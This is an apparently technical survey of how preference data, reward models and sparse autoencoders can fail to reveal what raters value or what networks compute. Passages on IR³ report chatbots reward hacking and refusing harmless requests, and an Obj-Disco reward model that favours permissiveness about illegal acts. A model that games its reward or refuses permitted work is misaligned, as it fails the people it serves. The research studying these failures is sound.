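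Reward differences between responses to the same prompt can be recovered more reliably. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that they are identifiable if, among other conditions, the people who judge one kind of response don't differ systematically from those who judge another. That condition often fails when users write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer them. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that jargon improves medical answers for everyone, when it only improves them for experts. Developers could avoid this by assigning prompts to raters at random, or by recording who the raters are and adjusting for it.

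### Disagreement that an average hides

Suppose 60% of raters choose response A over response B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.15. The overall share of choices for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.6,$$

exactly as if everybody chose A with probability 0.6. A reward model trained on the pooled choices puts A ahead by 0.41 points. The first group's own gap is 2.20 points in favour of A and the second group's is 1.73 in favour of B, so the pooled figure describes nobody.

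An analyst can tell the two populations apart by having each rater choose twice, provided that the two choices are independent once we know the rater's probability of choosing A:

| What one rater chooses | Two groups | Everyone alike |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 49.5% | 36% |
| A once and B once | 21% | 48% |
| B both times | 29.5% | 16% |

Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would look like a division into groups. Asking them again weeks later would reduce this effect.

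Two choices per rater can show that raters differ, but they don't determine the groups. An even split between raters who choose A 96.7% of the time and raters who choose it 23.3% of the time would produce the same table as the first population. A third choice distinguishes the two, because the chance of a rater choosing A all three times is 43.9% in the first population and 45.9% in this one. If there may be more groups, the analyst needs more choices from each rater. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves more generally that a finite number of two-way comparisons per person can't identify how preferences vary across a population, even with infinitely many people, while rankings of three or more responses can.

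Using many different pairs doesn't necessarily make up for the lack of repeated choices. Let $t$ measure how much more flattering one response is than another, and suppose that 60% of raters choose the more flattering one with probability $\sigma(t)$. The other 40% dislike flattery just as strongly. The pooled probability is

$$0.6\,\sigma(t) + 0.4\,\sigma(-t) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(t).$$

Suppose 20% of raters like flattery and 80% don't care about it. The pooled probability is $0.2\,\sigma(t) + 0.8 \times 0.5$. For every value of $t$, this equals $0.6\,\sigma(t) + 0.4\,\sigma(-t)$, the pooled probability when 60% of raters like flattery and 40% dislike it equally strongly. Pooled choices can therefore look the same whether everyone has a view about flattery or most people are indifferent.

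The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that when groups hold conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't determine both the size of the groups and what each one wants, however many comparisons there are. In a simulation with two groups that had opposite tastes over five attributes, the pooled model's weights shrank to almost zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices but 0.06–0.07 within the groups, so a developer who checked only the pooled error would have thought the model was good. In another simulation, the ratio of within-group to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences grew further apart.

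No sample size helps in the flattery example, but whether that holds in other cases depends on what the analyst assumes. If the analyst knows there are two groups, their tastes aren't mirror images, and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the pattern of pooled probabilities across many pairs can in principle reveal both groups. People follow that formula only roughly, so this method may be unreliable in practice. The position paper recommends that researchers disclose who the subgroups are, report the posterior within each of them, quantify what the data leave undetermined, and test how far the results depend on the assumed mixture.

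Raters can also choose differently without having conflicting values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a prompt may have several acceptable responses, but a single reward reduces them to one winner. A rater who is happy with either A or B still has to pick one, and that pick looks the same as a real preference.

### Pooled training as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns from mixed choices like these. It uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or beliefs about unseen events. The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters looked for the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, and a model trained on the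 combined data doesn't receive the instructions as input.

Their main theorem shows that pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that raters prefer it to another response from the set. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

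The reason is fairly simple. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, let $\hat u$ be the learned score, and let $n$ be the number of responses. At the best fit, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the training loss. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the conclusion, this condition is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b).$$

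The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model puts B first, about 0.31 points ahead of A, and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Without C in the dataset, the model would have put A first, even though raters' preferences between A and B would be the same. The order of A and B therefore depends partly on which other responses are in the dataset.

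*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The survey also repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution about the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless responses and changes as developers collect data.

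In the three-response example, an analyst with enough data could conclude from the gap between 58% and 40% that no single reward fits. Real datasets seldom allow this check because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, often only one person judges a given pair. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. An analyst who believed those answers would misjudge what the majority thinks of C.

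Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of them are too well off to need information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the well-off students make up 80% of users and get 1 unit of value from other content and none from the grant information, while the rest get 100 units from the grant information and none from the other content. On average, the grant information is worth 20 units and the other content 0.8, but users prefer the grant information in only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower. If users had given numerical ratings that reflected these values, ordinary least-squares regression would have recovered the averages.

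When raters choose noisily, how consistently they choose partly reflects the strength of their preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model and point out that it isn't clear whether standard training satisfies even the average user.

A reward model can score a response that divides people below one they agree on, even if the divisive response has a higher average value. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk by Hadfield-Menell (2023), gives an example in which each option is a number between 0 and 1 and is worth that number on average. Options above a threshold are worth double their number to half of the raters and nothing to the rest. The learned score peaks just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the option 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons with randomly chosen options, while the option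 1, which is worth more on average, wins 55%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. On HH-RLHF, the distributions were wider for responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Such responses are both helpful and harmful, so annotators following the two sets of instructions judge them differently. A wide distribution is a useful warning that hidden context matters, but it doesn't identify that context. The width also depends on modelling assumptions, because for any single pair of responses, a large gap between wide distributions can predict the same choices as a small gap between narrow ones.

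### What raises the score and what raters cared about

Even if all raters agree, an analyst who can explain a reward model's scores may still not know what the raters cared about. Suppose the raters wanted complete answers, and the complete answers in the training data were also the long ones. The network might have learned to count words, in which case "it rewards length" would correctly explain the scores but misdescribe what the raters wanted.

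An analyst can test the explanation without consulting anyone by padding a response with empty sentences and scoring it again. Finding out what the raters wanted requires either their judgments of the padded response or an assumption in place of those judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about what the data must contain, noting that no number of comparisons can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated factors, and that separating strongly correlated factors takes a great many comparisons.

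*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the factors behind the raters' intended preferences and discard the spurious ones. Its first theorem covers a bias the analyst can name and measure, such as length. The theorem assumes that hidden factors generate each text through an invertible process, and that changing the measured bias changes the probability of anything that depends on the spurious factors. The non-spurious factors are then identifiable as a group, up to an invertible transformation. But the theorem defines the non-spurious factors as the largest set that is statistically independent of the measured bias. If complete answers tend to be long, completeness isn't independent of length, so the method would discard it as spurious.

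The second theorem doesn't require anyone to name the bias. It uses several raters, each with a reward that is linear in some of the hidden factors, and recovers the factors that all the raters share. For these to be the genuine ones, every rater must care about every genuine factor, and no spurious factor may influence them all. The method can therefore remove flattery if only some raters enjoy it, but if they all do, flattery counts as genuine, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the data could show otherwise. Using agreement between people as the test of what they really value is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

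Ng and colleagues tested the first theorem on synthetic data, where they knew the hidden factors. They measured how well the recovered and true factors predicted each other, and the average $R^2$ was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. This tests recovery directly, but the data came from the kind of process the theorem assumes.

The true factors are unknown for real text, so the researchers planted biases and measured the reward model's accuracy when the bias changed. In one test, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right" to most of the preferred responses when the user's suggestion was correct, so that agreement predicted a good response. They then varied how reliably it did so. In the worst case, their model chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a second test, shoe reviews mentioned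 colour when positive and size when negative. Their model's worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model.

These results show that the method resists a bias the researchers had already identified and measured, but not that the remaining factors are what people value. The experiments on text also didn't cover the second theorem, which an analyst would need for an unknown bias. The separation itself may be incomplete, since a reward model trained only on the factors labelled spurious still reached 53% in the worst case of the shoe test.

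### Reconstructing what a network rewards

Other methods aim to explain a reward signal and leave the raters out of it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, which describes a reward as a weighted sum of a few objectives in plain English. It assumes that such a short description is a good approximation. The method uses copies of a chatbot saved at intervals while it trains on the reward:

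1. It finds prompts for which the current description predicts the reward badly.
2. A language model reads the chatbot's successive responses to those prompts and suggests objectives that could account for the change.
3. The method picks the suggestion that most reduces the error. Other language models check that its scores match its wording, and the method checks that the chatbot's score on it follows a regular trend during training.
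4. It repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds or until it has enough objectives.

One of the resulting lists, for a reward model meant to promote helpfulness, gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts.

Chen and colleagues scored each description by training a new chatbot on it and dividing that chatbot's true reward by the original chatbot's. The ratio consistently exceeded 90%, both for open-source reward models and for artificial rewards built from three known objectives. A high ratio means that the description is a good substitute for the reward in training, but the objectives could still be misnamed, because rewarding "detail" may produce much the same chatbot as rewarding "length".

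The ratio also depends on where the reward's zero is, which preference comparisons don't determine. If the original chatbot averages 2 and the new one averages 1, the ratio is 50%. Adding 10 to every score raises the ratio to 92% without changing the reward model's preferences. Using the difference between the two chatbots' scores on the same prompts would avoid this, since the added constants cancel.

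Chen and colleagues also ran the method 34 times on the helpfulness reward model and had a language model flag any misaligned objectives in the resulting lists. It flagged at least one in 58.8% of the runs. The rate was 0% for a simpler method that suggests all its objectives from one sample, and 44.1% for a hand-written list of 15 objectives. Nobody knew the true objectives here, so these figures measure how often objectives were flagged, not how often the flags were correct. In a separate test, human participants saw example responses and chose which of four objectives the responses illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so the link between the examples and the objectives' names was real but weak.

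Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start with even less. They assume access to a chatbot before and after training on a reward, but not to the reward model. If training reached its exact optimum, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original chatbot $\pi_0$, then the final chatbot $\pi_E$ satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

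where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The last term is another constant that depends only on the prompt, so the change in behaviour determines the reward up to the same shift as before, and up to its scale if $\beta$ is unknown. In practice they train a network to pick out the final chatbot's response from a set in which the others come from the original chatbot. The network's scores serve as the reconstructed reward.

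Beigi and colleagues tested this on five reward models that they had access to but withheld from the method. The reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true scores, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairwise preferences. Chatbots trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with chatbots trained on the true ones, close to the 50% expected if the chatbots were identical. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a reward model's scores. However, the true scores came from the reward models themselves, so the test does not check whether those scores measure response quality. If a reward model had learned to count words, a correct reconstruction would count words too.

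They then split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. To find the features behind reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores without doing what people want, they looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to known examples. The total contribution of these features was higher for a hacked response than for an ordinary one 86–91% of the time. Penalising them in further training cut the chatbot's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusal rate on harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

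The drop in needless refusals is better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the features were connected to the behaviour. But the researchers first had to decide what counted as hacking and supply around 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind. GPT-4o named each feature by summarising the passages that activated it most strongly. Beigi and colleagues concede that many rewards could explain the same chatbot's behaviour, and say they need only one that does so faithfully.

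### Factors that come with names

A developer can also build the factors into the reward model from the start. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that a judge first decides how much each objective, such as honesty or helpfulness, matters for a prompt, and then assesses features of the response, such as its coherence. Their model, variational reward modelling, treats the weights and the features as latent variables. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to one, and the features follow a Gaussian distribution. One part of the network infers these variables from the text, and another computes the reward from them.

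The model improved accuracy on a cleaned set of preference comparisons from 88.98% to 92.36%. This is a good result for a reward model, but it doesn't test whether the latent variables match anything in a judge's mind. Rotating the Gaussian features can leave every prediction unchanged, as can remixing any network's internal coordinates, so a feature that looks like "coherence" may be a blend of coherence and relevance.

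Liu and colleagues train the weights to match GPT-4's ratings of the preferred response on several named objectives, which gives each weight its name. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed this step, which they take as a sign that the model can discover such factors without help. It also means that accuracy can't show whether the names are right. The ratings are an odd source for the weights because they measure how good the response was on each objective, not how much the objective mattered. For example, the preferred answer to an arithmetic question may be honest even though honesty had nothing to do with why it was preferred.

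Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used a more direct method to build a reward model called ArmoRM. They trained each of its 19 heads, or separate outputs, by linear regression to predict ratings on one objective. Another network takes the prompt as input and sets each head's weight. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on.

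That test covers only the combined score. The heads' names are better justified than those of most latent variables, because each head learned from ratings that people or AI systems gave under a similar name. But most of the heads were highly correlated with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head from each of the others, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on a reference dataset. This removes a bias if raters were rewarding length itself, but it also removes some of the helpfulness signal if helpful answers really do need more words.

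The weights can also be puzzling. In an example from Wang and colleagues' model card for ArmoRM, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the head for code complexity gets the largest weight. That head may respond to something more general than code, or its weight may mostly offset the weights of other heads whose scores are correlated with its own, in which case no single weight means much.

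A small, informal audit checked how often each head gave a higher score to the response that people had preferred. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness head agreed with people only 43% of the time and the verbosity head 39%. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a head measures its attribute badly. The pairs came from both the helpfulness and the harmlessness instructions, and a perfect measure of verbosity would also agree with people 39% of the time if they preferred the shorter response in 61% of pairs.

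The audit then used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for several qualities, to build pairs of responses that differed clearly in one quality and little in the others. The verbosity head picked the more verbose response 95% of the time, and the complexity head picked the more complex one 86% of the time, though on only 35 pairs. When the pairs differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picked the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the "safety" head did so 71% of the time. The name "verbosity" therefore seems to fit, but "helpfulness" may describe something that several heads share.

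The audit reported results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but none of these is among the 19 names on the model card. Some of its figures must therefore belong to heads that Wang and colleagues trained to measure something else. The results for verbosity, complexity and helpfulness are easier to trust because those names appear on both lists, but the 71% for "safety" may be a different head's score.

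## Recovering variables from a network's activations

Each head of ArmoRM has a name because its developers trained it on ratings of a named quality. Most activations inside a network are not trained to match a named variable, so an analyst has to work out from them which variables the network computes, usually with no true values to check against.

Independent component analysis, a classic approach, assumes that the observations are mixtures of hidden variables that vary independently, as when two microphones each pick up the same two people talking. It searches for a way to unmix the observations into independent variables. This usually works when the mixing is linear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that it fails if the mixing can be nonlinear, because infinitely many ways of unmixing the same data then give independent variables, and almost none of them recovers the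 originals.

### Two pairs of variables that fit equally well

One case causes trouble even when the mixing is linear. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of the original pair is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) compares the distribution to a ball, which looks the same after any rotation. If $z_1$ is a response's quality and $z_2$ its flattery, then $u$ is proportional to their sum and $v$ to their difference, and the data can't show whether the real variables are $z_1$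 and $z_2$, $u$ and $v$, or a pair produced by some other rotation.

Other distributions are less symmetrical. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then $u$ reaches its maximum only when both equal 1, which forces $v$ to be zero. The analyst can therefore learn something about $v$ from $u$, and can reject the rotated pair because it isn't independent. This is why the linear method works on voices, whose loudness doesn't follow a bell curve.

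Nonlinear mixing removes that protection. A nonlinear function can turn any continuous variable into a Gaussian one, so the analyst could transform each of the evenly spread variables this way, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and reverse the transformation. This gives two new variables that are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, but each is a blend of both originals. The angle of rotation can also vary with the distance from the origin, and then no linear map recovers the true variables.

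### What makes the variables identifiable

To rule out the rotated pair, the analyst needs information that changes when the variables rotate. A second environment can provide it. Suppose $z_1$ has a variance of 4 instead of 1 in another batch of data, while the mixing stays the same. In that batch, $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of −0.6, but $z_1$ and $z_2$ are still independent. Among linear unmixings, only the true pair is independent in both batches. If both variances had risen to 4, the second batch would not have ruled out the rotated pair.

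Labels can also help recover hidden variables when the mixing is nonlinear. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, consider images with class labels, where each class involves only some of the hidden concepts. In their example, sharks involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". They prove that comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to one class from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles can't separate "predator" from "sleek body", though, because both belong only to sharks. With enough sufficiently different classes, the analyst can recover every class-dependent concept, up to the order of the concepts and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. If the classes are too similar for that, some concepts may still be identifiable.

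Interventions distinguish the true variables from rotated versions of them more directly. If a researcher can move a cup across a table without moving the knife beside it, only one of the true variables changes, whereas both variables in a rotated pair would change.

The analyst can also use information about which measurements each variable affects. Suppose an object's position and colour affect different measurements. A rotation that mixes the two produces variables that each affect both sets. Zheng and colleagues therefore choose the rotation that gives the fewest effects of variables on measurements. They prove that this recovers each variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same measurements and the effects don't cancel in special ways. The method needs a representation that is already correct up to a rotation. Some other methods rely on anchor features, which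 are measurements that only one hidden variable affects. This is a stronger requirement, because variables with their own anchors necessarily affect different sets of measurements.

None of these remedies shows what each recovered variable represents. If the assumptions hold, an analyst who has recovered the variables up to order and scale knows that one of them is flattery, but still has to find out which.

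### More variables than dimensions

Networks probably represent many more concepts than a layer has activations. To recover these concepts, researchers usually assume sparsity, meaning that only a few are active at once.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out when this is enough for a network trained to classify its inputs. They assume that the correct label depends on weighted sums of the hidden variables $z$, and they count how many independent sums it depends on. If a layer has at least that many dimensions, then every perfectly trained network computes activations whose useful part is linear in the hidden variables:

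$$a = Az.$$

If the layer has fewer dimensions, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly, and no linear map can recover them.

A linear mixture is better than an arbitrary one, but it still doesn't isolate any variable. Zhou and Klindt prove that the variables can be isolated under either of two sets of conditions. In the first, the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, its activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. Under further assumptions about the data, each neuron then ends up encoding a single variable. The second allows more variables than dimensions, but requires that at most $k$ variables are active at once and that every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent.

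The number $2k$ appears because the difference between two $k$-sparse vectors has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If two different $k$-sparse vectors $z$ and $z'$ produced the same activations, then $A(z - z') = 0$, so the columns of $A$ corresponding to those nonzero entries would be linearly dependent, which the condition forbids.

For example, three concepts can share a two-dimensional layer if their directions lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Any two of these directions are linearly independent, so the activations determine which concept is active as long as there is only one. But the first and third directions add up to the second, so if two concepts can be active together, the same activations could come from the second alone or from the first and third together. An analyst who picks the sparser explanation is relying on an assumption, and will be wrong whenever the first and third are active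 together.

The theorem guarantees a unique answer when $A$ is known, but the analyst of a real network has to learn the directions as well. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, sparse regression with supervision recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly. An unsupervised method, which had to learn the directions too, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did worse as more became active. Zhou and Klindt also concede that whether a true sparse process underlies real data may be a philosophical question that no amount of data will settle.

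### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for learning the directions from activations alone. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction $f_j$ and using only a few at a time:

$$a = \sum_j c_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } c_j = 0.$$

The autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder takes the activations and computes a coefficient $\hat c_j \ge 0$ for each entry in a large dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction $d_j$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat a$. In the traditional version, training minimises

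$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \hat c_j.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers hope that the learned directions $d_j$ will match the true directions $f_j$.

Researchers usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They reasonably took a high value as a sign of success, because wrong directions should leave large errors if the autoencoder can use only a handful of entries for each input.

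But wrong directions sometimes achieve a lower training loss than the correct ones. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with strength 1 whenever the text mentions a golden retriever. The correct dictionary needs two coefficients for that text, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. An autoencoder could instead learn a single entry that points halfway between the two, use it with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and turn its "dog" entry off for golden retrievers. The reconstruction is just as exact and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the false dictionary. An analyst would then find an entry that seems to mean "dog" but stays off for golden retrievers, which researchers call feature absorption.

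### Trials with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has also recovered the features that produced them. They chose the features themselves, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They also gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real network.

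The comparison covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more dictionary entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of its dictionary.

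In the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A wrong dictionary can approximate most activations because 3,200 adjustable directions in only 100 dimensions allow so many combinations of 20 directions.

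In the more realistic setting, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages count rare and common features equally. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK's result is therefore better than it sounds for describing what the network usually does, but not for finding a rare but dangerous behaviour. Weighting by frequency also wouldn't change the poor results in the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common.

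Real features also tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built a larger artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, in which some features are correlated and many form hierarchies like the one linking dogs and golden retrievers. No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka did best, and the average F1 score of its entries at detecting their matching features peaked at about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of an entry's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches.) Probes trained on the true labels scored 0.97, so the information was present in linear form but the autoencoders had not isolated it. Part of the reason may be that the autoencoders had only 4,096 entries, since training rewards blending features when a dictionary is too small. Real autoencoders are probably too small as well.

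Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of any design in that test but was poor at recovery, so an analyst who chose between the autoencoders by reconstruction would have picked the wrong one. Matching Pursuit selects its entries one at a time, taking whichever best fits what remains unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse.

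### What TopK's success depends on

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's near-perfect result to its strict limit on the number of dictionary entries used for each input, which allows fewer alternative dictionaries. BatchTopK can use extra entries on inputs that its dictionary fits badly, which reduces the need to correct the dictionary. On this account, TopK did well because its restriction suited how the data arose and excluded most of the false solutions.

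A fixed limit may still be the wrong assumption for language models. The artificial inputs all had roughly 20 active features, while a full stop and a line of legal argument may need very different numbers. The exact limit also can't fully explain TopK's advantage. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where about 34 features are active on average, TopK again recovered the features best, but it did better with a limit of 100 than 20. Matryoshka came last in their runs but first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't include TopK and used a different training set-up. So even with known features, the ranking of designs depends on details of the experiment. On real activations, where nobody can measure recovery, TopK showed no comparable advantage.

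### A null test with random components

In a drug trial, the placebo group shows how much patients improve without the drug. Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to autoencoders trained on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. If a score measures how well an autoencoder has learned the network's features, then an autoencoder that is prevented from learning them should score much worse. They built three such baselines:

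- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, which largely fix what each entry responds to. It learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder's directions.

They compared the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction and on three tests that researchers had used as evidence of meaningful features. In the interpretability test, one language model describes an entry from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. Probing measures how well a single entry can classify texts, for example by sentiment. Editing measures whether changing some entries alters one fact in the model's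 output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

The best baseline, which varied by test, scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
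|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained version was significantly better than a baseline on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-entry probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Training helps, but often by less than one would expect if the scores mainly reflected correct features.

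The baselines are also less random than their names suggest, because two of the three have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when an entry is active, and the interpretability and probing tests depend on when entries are active. The baseline with a frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for those tests, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5.

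The soft-frozen decoder can also learn quite a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some feature of the network, which would almost never happen by chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that possible similarity to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops are stronger evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' point than the headline comparison, because the decoder could learn much less under the tighter limit.

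This kind of null test can discredit a score without showing that the trained autoencoder has failed. If an autoencoder with mostly random directions can edit facts nearly as well as a trained one, success at editing is weak evidence that the trained directions are right, though they may still be. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a conclusion about the method itself. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the gaps on each test separately.

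Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on randomly initialised language models and still found entries with plausible descriptions, as cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Such a model has learned nothing, so any patterns those entries pick up must come from the text and the architecture.

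### Whether the tests can tell good from bad

A trained autoencoder and a baseline might also score alike because the test is too crude to separate them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Running each test five times on the same autoencoder showed how much the scores vary by chance. Two single runs of one-entry probing have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is slightly more than the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues report between the trained autoencoder and the best baseline. (They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise.)

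Chanin then used the artificial features of SynthSAEBench to test whether higher scores went with better recovery. Higher probing scores mostly did, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when a single entry had to detect a single feature. But the test was often too easy. When a probe could use 16 entries, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between the autoencoders' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

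Two other tests, which delete the entries linked to a concept and measure how selective the effect is, were much worse. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoders trained. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders at its standard setting. Chanin recommends abandoning both. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5, but even that had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

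### Training the autoencoder again

Researchers can check a dictionary without knowing the true features by retraining it with a different random seed. If the dictionary reflects something definite in the network, the new run should produce most of the same entries. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of entries were shared between runs.

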